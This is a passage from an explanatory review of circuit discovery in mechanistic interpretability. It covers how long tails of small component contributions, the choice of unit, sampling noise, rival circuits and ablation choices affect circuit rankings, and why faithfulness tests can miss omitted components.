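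When the cumulative effect is plotted against the number of components kept, the curve rises steeply, bends sharply after the fifth component, and then rises slowly over a long range. The components after the bend add up to 60 units, more than the first five combined. The bend still looks like a natural place to stop, because the sixth component adds only a fortieth as much as the fifth. Patching the later components one at a time would only confirm that each has an effect of 0.2.

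Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the circuits researchers find are often messy and not very faithful. It suggests that perhaps a few components explain some of a real model's behaviour and the rest comes from "a long tail of slightly helpful components". This was a guess to explain poor faithfulness scores, but later experiments have measured the tail more directly.

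### Circuit size and the faithfulness target

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured how many connections a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness on the indirect object task. The seven models were copies of GPT-2 small, each trained on another billion tokens. One had ordinary training, and the other six had adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small harmful changes to its input. All seven still chose the right name more than 99% of the time.

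Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections among the heads and MLP layers with a gradient method, kept the top k at their clean values, and set the rest to their corrupted values. The table gives the first k that reached each target in the standard model and in the most robust of the other models.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
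| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For the standard model, raising the target from 85% to 95% increases the circuit from 3% of all connections to 49%. These sizes are rough because Elimadi about doubled k between tests. The true size for 95% is between 8,000 and 16,000 connections.

Some of this growth may come from errors in the ranking. If a few important connections are scored far too low, the circuit must include thousands of useless ones before it reaches them, and the curve flattens as it would if many connections each contributed a little. A reader cannot tell these two cases apart from the curve alone.

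The tail also depends on training. All six adversarially trained models reached 95% with 2,000 connections, although their training did not reward small circuits. Below 80%, however, the standard model needed fewer connections than the most robust one, so someone who stopped at 70% would conclude that the standard model was simpler.

### How the choice of unit changes the list

Researchers choose what counts as one component, and this choice can move a concept up or down the ranking. Suppose the model in the first example also uses a concept that contributes 10 units. If a sparse autoencoder represents the concept as one latent, that latent ranks first. If another dictionary for the same model splits the concept over 40 latents that contribute 0.25 units each, they take ranks 6 to 45. A top-20 filter then keeps 15 of them, which together contribute 3.75 units, and a top-five filter keeps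 none.

Feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace a single one, tends to increase with the size of the dictionary. A latent for plural nouns in a small dictionary might become separate latents for plural animals, tools and professions in a larger one. A researcher can partly correct for this by grouping related latents and scoring each group, but must first recognise that they belong together.

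The concept may also be missing from the dictionary and end up in the error term ε. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that this error can contain real concepts, either because the dictionary had no room for them or because it learned their directions slightly wrong. If researchers score ε as a component, as Marks and colleagues do, the 10 units still rank near the top, but they have no label and are mixed with everything else the dictionary missed. If researchers leave ε out, the 10 units disappear from both the ranking and the total.

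Elimadi also counted latents, using an autoencoder at one layer of the standard model. On the indirect object task, 1,612 latents were active at the relevant positions. The top 48 accounted for half of the total absolute attribution, 193 for 80%, and 343 for 90%. That total leaves out the autoencoder's error term, so if the error term matters, the 343 latents account for less than 90% of what the layer contributes.

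Dividing attention heads into smaller pieces also changes the result. GPT-2 small has a total of 156 attention heads and MLP layers, but Oskin divides a model of the same design into 46,080 neurons and attention channels (a channel is one of the 64 numbers that a head reads and passes on). For a typical prediction in that model, 53 of these pieces cover 90% of the net contribution, but it takes 23,971 to cover 90% of the total of their absolute values.

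The gap arises because most of the contributions cancel, as in Oskin's other models. When the largest positive contributions are added first, the cumulative total first crosses the 90% line at 53 components. It then climbs to about 21 times its final value before the negative contributions bring it back down.

Researchers have not agreed on a unit that avoids these problems. *ADAG* (2026) notes that circuit-tracing methods still differ on which unit to use and how to measure its importance. Learned latents don't necessarily give shorter lists of components than the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

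Learned units can even change the apparent structure of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a related kind of dictionary, whose latents can write to several later layers, on a toy model with a known mechanism. The dictionary could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step contributions that gave the same output, so a researcher who ranked those contributions would be ranking terms in a sum that the model did not compute.

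### The circuit for in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a long tail of small contributions. Gao and Gao studied how a model learns arbitrary labels from its prompt. For instance, the prompt might label several complaints "bar" and several compliments "foo", then give a new complaint for the model to label. The score is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. A margin of one nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

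Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads. About 90 of them, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of examples that resemble the new sentence and copy those labels forward. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing 20 readers together, on new prompts, lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02 nats.

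The pattern was stronger in Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and Gao tested 288 of its heads one at a time, and 271 changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. They then selected the 24 heads whose removal had helped most and removed them together on new prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The selected heads, called brakes, push against the label the model has seen most recently.

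Gao and Gao explain the large numbers by how little each head can write. If the margin M is a sum of direct contributions from heads, and no head contributes more than β, then

number of heads ≥ M / β

No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads, and many more were involved. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class moved the margin by 1.33 nats. Half of that change came from 14 heads, and 80% of it from 46.

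To test the whole circuit, they left 79 named heads and the late MLP layers unchanged and replaced the output of every other head at the final position with either its average over similar prompts or its output on one such prompt. They report that the circuit kept about 60% of the margin, with individual figures ranging from 49% to 77% depending on the kind of label and the replacement. A random set of about the same size kept little or nothing.

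The first set to match the intact model on both kinds of label had 189 heads. With symbols as labels, however, this circuit's margin was 1.44 nats, compared with 0.55 in the intact model. Many of the 963 heads outside the circuit suppress the answer, so an explanation of the intact model's margin has to include some of them too. The test also left every earlier position in the prompt untouched. It therefore shows which heads can read the stored examples, but not which heads stored them.

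Part of the loss with 79 heads came from the first 20 layers. Of the 640 heads there, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats when removed alone. Removing all the unnamed heads together lowered the margin by about 0.3 nats for labels made of rare words and just under 0.2 for symbols. Adding the strongest few to the circuit hardly reduced the loss. Gao and Gao describe this part as "six hundred effects of a few thousandths each". If all those effects had the same sign and added, they would total well over one nat, so many must cancel or overlap.

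### Models trained to be sparse

Some models are designed so that their behaviour depends on far fewer small contributions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

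The OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of accuracy while holding the rest of the model at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The quotation mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is as small as a single neuron or channel.

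The team also used one of these circuits to predict a failure. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the whole text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The full model failed this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size because the team derived the prediction from the mechanism and tested it on unpruned models.

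Even this account covers only six channels of a pruned circuit that also contained 11 other attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in the harder tasks were often still spread over several nodes. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability, so the method does not offer a way to remove the many small contributions from a frontier model.

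*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication published in February 2026, reproduced the main results but gave reasons to doubt that the small circuits show how the full models work. The pruning method also found circuits that did well on a nonsense task. Some pruned circuits lacked attention patterns that were important in the full model, and some nodes played different roles after pruning. A search for the smallest working circuit can therefore produce one that works differently from the full model. The 16-fold difference is good evidence that sparse models contain smaller sufficient circuits, but weaker evidence that the full models use only those circuits.

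### When the tail is part of the mechanism

A component with a small attribution score may carry information about the answer, provide general support that almost any behaviour needs, or add noise. An explanation can ignore the noise and mention the support briefly, but it is incomplete if it omits the components that carry information about the answer. A score of 0.2 does not distinguish these cases, so the useful experiments test the low-scoring components as a group.

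One approach is to vary what replaces a component's output. Using an average over prompts from the same task preserves whatever the component does on all of them and removes only what changes from prompt to prompt. If performance still falls, the component probably carried information about the particular prompt. This happens with the early heads in Gao and Gao's study, which help determine whether the new sentence is, say, a complaint. Gao and Gao treat them as the circuit's input instead of part of the circuit. That boundary is reasonable, but the behaviour still depends on these heads.

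With averages taken from ordinary text instead, the named heads kept none of the margin and did no better than a random set or no heads at all. Replacing about a thousand heads with unsuitable values had pushed the model into a state that its late layers could not use. This failure shows that the model needs roughly normal outputs from its other heads, but it does not show which of them find the answer.

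Another test is to ablate a circuit and see whether accuracy on unrelated tasks falls as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did this for six tasks in five models. When the components were heads and whole MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second ranking method, the difference was 5.4 points. So general support extends beyond the tail and can also explain why components at the top of the list score highly.

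Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks but varied from one prompt to the next. The study took the top 10% of components for each prompt and kept those that appeared for at least half the prompts. These recurring components made up a median of 89% of a single prompt's circuit when the components were heads and MLP layers, but only 4% when they were neurons.

Averaging scores over prompts can create the appearance of a long tail of small contributions. A neuron that contributes 8 units on one prompt in 40, and nothing on the others, has the same average as a neuron that always contributes 0.2. The first neuron is a major part of the mechanism on the prompts where it acts. Plotting the scores for individual prompts before averaging would show the difference.

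Gao and Gao also tested whether a few strong heads could replace many. They removed 17 of 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats for rare words, and then multiplied the output of the other three by four. The margin was still 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse. If the 17 had only strengthened the same signal, amplifying the other three should have made up for their removal, so the 17 apparently carried information that the other three lacked.

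Oskin gives the best evidence that much of the tail is support. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of what it received, whatever the model is about to predict. A search also found small sets of neurons and channels, typically eight per set, that could produce the model's predicted token while everything else at that position was set to zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. The eight with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time, so the sufficient set was usually not the top-ranked components.

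The sets were about as small when Oskin replaced the other components with the output of the fixed linear function instead of zero (a median of 18, compared with 16 for zeros under the same search). This makes it less likely that the result comes from putting the model in an unnatural state.

But Oskin's test is easier to pass than Gao and Gao's. It requires only that the right token scores highest, by any margin, and zeroing the components that aren't kept also removes support for rival tokens. For 12% of predictions, the right token scored highest with no components kept, and Oskin excluded those. The search also used the known answer at every step, and often found quite different sets that worked equally well. A tail of small contributions can be unnecessary for choosing a token and still determine how strongly the model prefers it, which is what Gao and Gao measured.

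### Why a short list looks modular

Suppose two tasks each depend on five large components of their own and on the same 300 small ones. With the numbers from the first example, the small components produce 60% of each effect. The two top-five lists would not overlap, so a diagram drawn from them would show two separate modules, even though the tasks share 300 of the 310 components they use between them. Deleting the first task's five large components would leave most of that behaviour in place, and editing the small ones would change both tasks.

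A short list hides sharing in this way whenever the shared components are weaker than the specialised ones, but the choice of unit can hide even the strongest shared components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, mainly because they contained the same MLP layers. Ranking only attention heads, as the original work on indirect objects did, would not reveal this overlap. Splitting the MLP layers into neurons would not reveal it either, since different tasks may use different neurons within the same layer.

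Narrow prompts can also make components look more specialised than they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that most components do many different things across the full range of text a model processes, but may do only one of them on sentences that follow a single template. A label based on those sentences leaves out the component's other jobs.

Gao and Gao's circuit shows how much the set of heads that appear to form a module can change with the prompts. Of the 189 heads in their final set, 110 were identified using prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". When the labels were arbitrary symbols, those heads attended to the prompt in much the same way but barely affected the answer. On the prompts with meaningful words, the original Qwen circuit kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that follows the examples.

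## Unstable rankings and rival circuits

Researchers score components on a sample of prompts, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. Because they explain only the components that score above a cut-off, small differences in scores can change which ones they explain. Some components are therefore included or left out partly by chance.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a model has 1,000 components and none of them affects the behaviour on average. Patching one still changes the output on any single prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation to 1.0 / √100 = 0.1. A researcher then keeps the ten components with the highest averages.

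About 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so the cut-off falls at about 0.23. The ten scores above it average about 0.26. If the researcher measures the same ten components on 100 fresh prompts, their scores will average about zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Choosing components for their high scores also selects for chance errors that raised those scores.

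Noise also keeps components with real effects off the list. Suppose ten of the 1,000 components have a true effect of 0.2, and the errors are independent. Only about three of the ten make the list, and components with no effect fill the other seven places. With 400 prompts, the noise falls to 0.05, and eight or nine of the ten make the list.

Researchers can verify the list by exact patching, which removes the error of the gradient approximation. If they patch on the same prompts that produced the ranking, the sampling error remains.

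### Double dipping and its remedies

Double dipping means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this by computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for whichever candidate scored highest. These intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so in 89% of simulations when the real effects were strong and 78% when they were moderate, but in under 1% when there were none. Double dipping therefore does little harm when a component scores far above the rest, but a lot when it barely made the list.

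Widening every interval to allow for the number of candidates (a Bonferroni correction) helps only on average. In a simulation with one real effect, the wider intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a wrong candidate scored highest, so a researcher would be overconfident in exactly those cases.

Data splitting avoids the problem by ranking components on one set of prompts and measuring the top-ranked ones on another. The measurements are unbiased even if the researcher chose the components informally. But ranking on 50 prompts instead of 100 raises the noise in the example from 0.1 to 0.14, which reduces the number of real components in the top ten from about three to fewer than two.

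Selective inference can use all the data for both steps and correct for the selection mathematically. It compares a score only with other scores high enough to make the list. Suppose the eleventh-highest score is 0.25, and a component on the list scored 0.26. If its true effect is zero,

P(score > 0.26) = 0.0047

P(score > 0.26, given that it is above 0.25) = 0.0047 / 0.0062 = 0.75

The correction eliminates what looked like strong evidence of an effect. A score of 0.50 would still be evidence of an effect after the correction, with a probability of about 1 in 20,000. Neufeld and colleagues explain that this method gives extremely wide intervals for candidates that barely won. It also requires researchers to state the selection rule exactly, which they can't do if they tried several thresholds and kept the most readable diagram.

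Many circuit researchers can avoid these trade-offs because their templates generate as many prompts as they want. They can rank components on a large set of prompts and test them on a fresh set, as Gao and Gao did with their groups of heads. But fresh prompts and statistical corrections can't recover a real component that ranked below the cut-off.

### How much discovered circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the choice of prompts changes a circuit. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, meaning samples of prompts drawn with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each one. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

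J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The average over all pairs, models and tasks was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 72% of their connections. The average hides large differences:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
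| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Every search on GPT-2 small found the same agreement circuit. The Llama circuits look much less stable, but many of them were tiny and reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. One search on indirect objects in the Instruct model kept only seven connections, so swapping a single one would lower the index to 6/8 = 0.75. That circuit also gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

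New datasets from the same generators gave a higher average overlap, 0.790. A new dataset should change the scores about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with new datasets.

The variation remains even with exact patching, because a connection's true effect differs from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues exactly patched every connection in GPT-2 small on two tasks and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

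Averaging still helps. If a score's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to separate a strong connection from a weak one, but not to order two connections whose scores differ by 2%. When many scores lie close to the cut-off, small errors can change a large share of the connections selected.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small by varying the prompts, the scoring method, the averaging rule and the type of ablation together. Almost 99% of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in none of the circuits. Of the 464 that appeared in at least one, only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

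In the Instruct model, two sets of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the year task, with only three connections in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure of accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

As a tentative minimum, Méloux and his co-authors suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. The index counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could fail the test because its other connections change, even if the core produces nearly all of the circuit's effect.

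### Better scores and different templates

A better scoring method can reduce some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace integrated gradients with a measure called conductance. Both follow the model as its input moves in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. They combine the steps differently:

integrated gradients = total change in activation × average gradient

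conductance = sum over steps of (gradient at that step × change in activation during that step)

Suppose an activation rises by 0.1 in the first step, where the gradient is 5, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 1. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 3 = 3. Conductance gives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, because the steep gradient applied to only a tenth of the change.

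Wu and his co-authors ran conductance and integrated gradients on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, and they reproduced the behaviour about equally well.

Rewording the prompts caused a different kind of variation, which better scoring did not remove. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. The circuits for the indirect-object and year tasks also depended on the template.

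If the model handles two templates differently, averaging scores over both mixes the two in proportion to how many prompts of each kind the researcher included. A larger sample makes the average more precise, but the average still doesn't describe how the model handles either template. Researchers can score each template separately, but they can't list every way of phrasing a task.

The weight-sparse models from OpenAI did not clearly solve this problem. In sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. Overlap may have increased only because a model with fewer connections has to reuse them.

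### When several circuits pass the same test

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, but non-identifiability remains even with unlimited data. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate fits the evidence and satisfies the rules for judging explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with an OR gate fed by two components, A and B, that both copy the model's input. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the third but leaves the other two tied.

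Intervening on single components distinguishes the circuits, which testing on ordinary inputs alone could not do. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces B to 1, the full model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only A outputs 0. Forcing A to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only B. Only the circuit with both components matches the model in every case.

Small networks can have far more than three candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they also counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. They found 536 on average, which gives about 45,500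 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements. Causal tests on single components are therefore not always enough to select one explanation.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the search began with circuits, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The count fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which uses the same parts for many tasks, is less ambiguous than a toy network of the same size.

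These counts make the problem look larger than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so passing the test is easy. Two circuits also count separately even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect. But the 159 placements include two different algorithms, and merging similar circuits would not reconcile those.

### Rival circuits in language models

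Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but they can search specifically for rivals. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) first found a circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small by training an on-off switch for each connection. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Each circuit had to work with all connections outside it set to zero.

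The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.041), about twice the roughly 46 that two random circuits of those sizes would share. Eight other benchmark tasks also yielded pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap.

This shows that two very different sets of connections can each be sufficient, but not that the model contains two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, although 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent backup, the model could still have done the task. Either the 96 shared connections were essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

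Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times and found that only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. They take this as evidence against a common core, but appearing in all 20 circuits is a strict requirement. A connection that each search finds with probability 0.8 has only a 1% chance of meeting it.

With those 11 connections alone, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one more than 90% of the time. With a chain of just three of them, from the input through the first MLP layer to head L10H7 and then to the output, it did so 87% of the time. It is surprising that L10H7 helps solve the task, because it is a negative name mover, a type of head that normally attends to "Mary" and suppresses it.

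A likely explanation is that the circuit leaves out the inputs that control the head's attention, so the head attends equally to every word. It then lowers the logit of each name once per occurrence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If so, the chain gets the right answer by a shortcut that the intact model does not use, and the sufficiency test does not detect this.

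A stricter test leaves fewer rival circuits. Edge pruning, another search method, found indirect object circuits whose overlap (Jaccard index) was as low as 0.064 when they only had to get the answer right. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 0.34. Much of the disagreement under the first test therefore arose because many different circuits could pass it.

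Some of the remaining disagreement comes from arbitrary choices in the search. ACDC, an automated greedy search, tests connections in a fixed order. When Chen and his co-authors changed only the order of the heads within each layer, the circuits had 353 connections on average but only 174 in common. The numbering of heads within a layer has no meaning, so these differences don't reflect anything about the model. Changing only the names in the prompts also changed the circuits that attribution patching selected.

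### Rival subsets of one short list

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for rival circuits within the output of a single attribution filter. He asked three small models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba, and the right answer is Scar.

For each question, he ranked neurons with a gradient estimate, patched the top 300 exactly, and kept 12. Replacing those 12 neurons' activations with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer Simba. Across all questions, such patches changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

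He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer ranged from one neuron to eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is unreliable, but the pattern is expected from simple arithmetic.

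Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 logit and their effects add. If the lead is 4, any five of them reverse it, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The neurons have the same roles in both cases, so whether the explanation looks unique depends on how close the model was to changing its answer.

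In these experiments, adding up individual effects explained most of the variation between subsets, so many of the rival circuits may be parts of one distributed mechanism. The search also covered only the 12 neurons that the filter had kept, so it would miss any groups containing other neurons that may have the same effect.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, the importance of 12 neurons depended on the type of ablation. Setting their activations to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions did almost nothing. Those activations were nearly the same on every question, so the first ranking had picked out neurons that provide general support rather than anything specific to Paris or Stockholm.

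### Versions of one mechanism or accidents of the settings

These results may mean that the rival circuits are interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Each of their prompts contained five random words, a sixth, ten others, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with four sets of words ranging from rare to common, plus a mixed set. They ran each search three times with new words.

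In the largest model, two circuits for the same set of words had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and two circuits for different sets had 0.366. A researcher who compared only one circuit from each set might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different routes. The functional tests did not support this:

- Circuits from repeated searches were almost equally accurate on one another's prompts, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.
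- In the largest model, adding the connections found for only one set of words to the common core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others.
- In every model except the smallest, when the team moved activations from a prompt with one set of words into a prompt with another, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

When the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, the same methods found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This makes it less likely that the tests were simply too weak to detect a difference. Still, the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones, perhaps because the common-word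 circuits were smaller.

The other reading is that a published circuit is largely an accident of the settings. The effects of head order, ablation type and averaging rule support this reading, as does the three-connection chain if it solves the task by a shortcut. Wu and colleagues' results fit neither reading well, because their circuits varied with the template, which is a real property of the prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the form of the task, so their evidence of interchangeability does not extend to new templates.

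Both readings can be partly right about a single circuit. The model may have one copying mechanism with many redundant connections, while the search settings determine which of those connections the search returns. A claim about the mechanism could then be correct even if a claim about a particular connection is not.

Whether rival circuits matter depends on how someone uses the explanation. Méloux, Portet and their co-authors note that on a pragmatic view, several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each one predicts and controls the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to change a model's answer, but it doesn't justify concluding that an omitted component plays no part, because a rival circuit may contain that component.

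Repeating the search gives better grounds for such a conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in every model except the smallest, connections chosen for at least three of the five sets of words closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit. Counting how often each connection appears is therefore more informative than publishing one circuit or keeping only the connections found in every run. But repetition averages out only errors that change from run to run. If a component's score is too low for the same reason every time, as with a saturated attention head or a silent backup, every circuit will omit it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the component is unimportant.

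## Why checks made after selection miss what was left out

Researchers usually test a circuit before they publish it, most often for faithfulness. If it scored badly, they would look for missing parts, but a circuit can get a perfect score even when parts are missing.

### A circuit that passes with a part missing

Suppose components A and B carry the same signal to a third component, D, which writes the answer. D needs the signal from only one of them. The model's output is 1 when it can do the task and 0 when it can't, and a search has returned the circuit {A, D}.

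| Ablated | Output of the circuit | Output of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 |

The circuit matches the model when nothing is ablated, so its faithfulness is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1. It also passes the minimality test, because removing either member makes it fail. Only ablating A alone shows that the circuit is missing something, because the model still works without A and the circuit doesn't.

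Wang and colleagues' completeness test compares the circuit and the model in this way for many subsets of the circuit. Later researchers often use a quicker test, in which they ablate the whole circuit and check that the model can no longer do the task. Chen and colleagues show that, to pass this removal test on a single gate, a circuit must include every input to an OR gate but only one input to an AND gate, whereas faithfulness requires the reverse.

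A whole circuit can pass both tests and still leave out a component. The circuit {A, D} omits B, yet it is faithful, and ablating it reduces the model's output to 0. Ablating D breaks the model whether or not B is there, so the removal test can't show that B is missing.

Testing random subsets has a similar weakness. Suppose a circuit contains A and nine components that the model can't do without. A subset exposes B only if it includes A and none of the other nine, as one random subset in 1,024 does. This may partly explain why the indirect object circuit appeared complete when tested with random subsets, while a greedy search found large mismatches.

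Ablating each member separately would take only ten tests here. But if three components were redundant and the circuit contained two of them, both the circuit and the model would still work without either one. A researcher would have to ablate both components together to see a difference between the circuit and the model. That difference would show only that something was missing, and finding it would take another search outside the circuit.

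### How the ablation changes the score

The same circuit can have very different faithfulness scores depending on how they are measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also retested the indirect object circuit, whose published score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the score rose, and in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis the median was well above 100%. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

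The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit. An average of 100% can also hide errors on every prompt, as it does in this example. For the real circuit, the middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

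Ablation may also leave part of a component's function intact. Miller and colleagues describe a toy transformer, compiled from a short program, that reports what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One connection carries only token positions to an attention head, and these don't change between prompts. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt has no effect, so a circuit that omits the connection looks perfect under this test, but setting the value to zero breaks the circuit.

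Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide what the explanation should cover. They suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include how GPT-2 comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation for one that can leave this out. The choice matters for omissions because the prompts that kept a component out of the ranking can also keep it working during the faithfulness test, in which case testing on more prompts of the same kind won't reveal the omission.

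Some tests restore connections that the search left out. If a search selects three of a head's 100 outgoing connections, a common procedure keeps all 100 when testing the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of their copying circuits by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

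- **Equivalence:** The circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts and worse on the rest.
- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should have no statistical relation to the intact model's score.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

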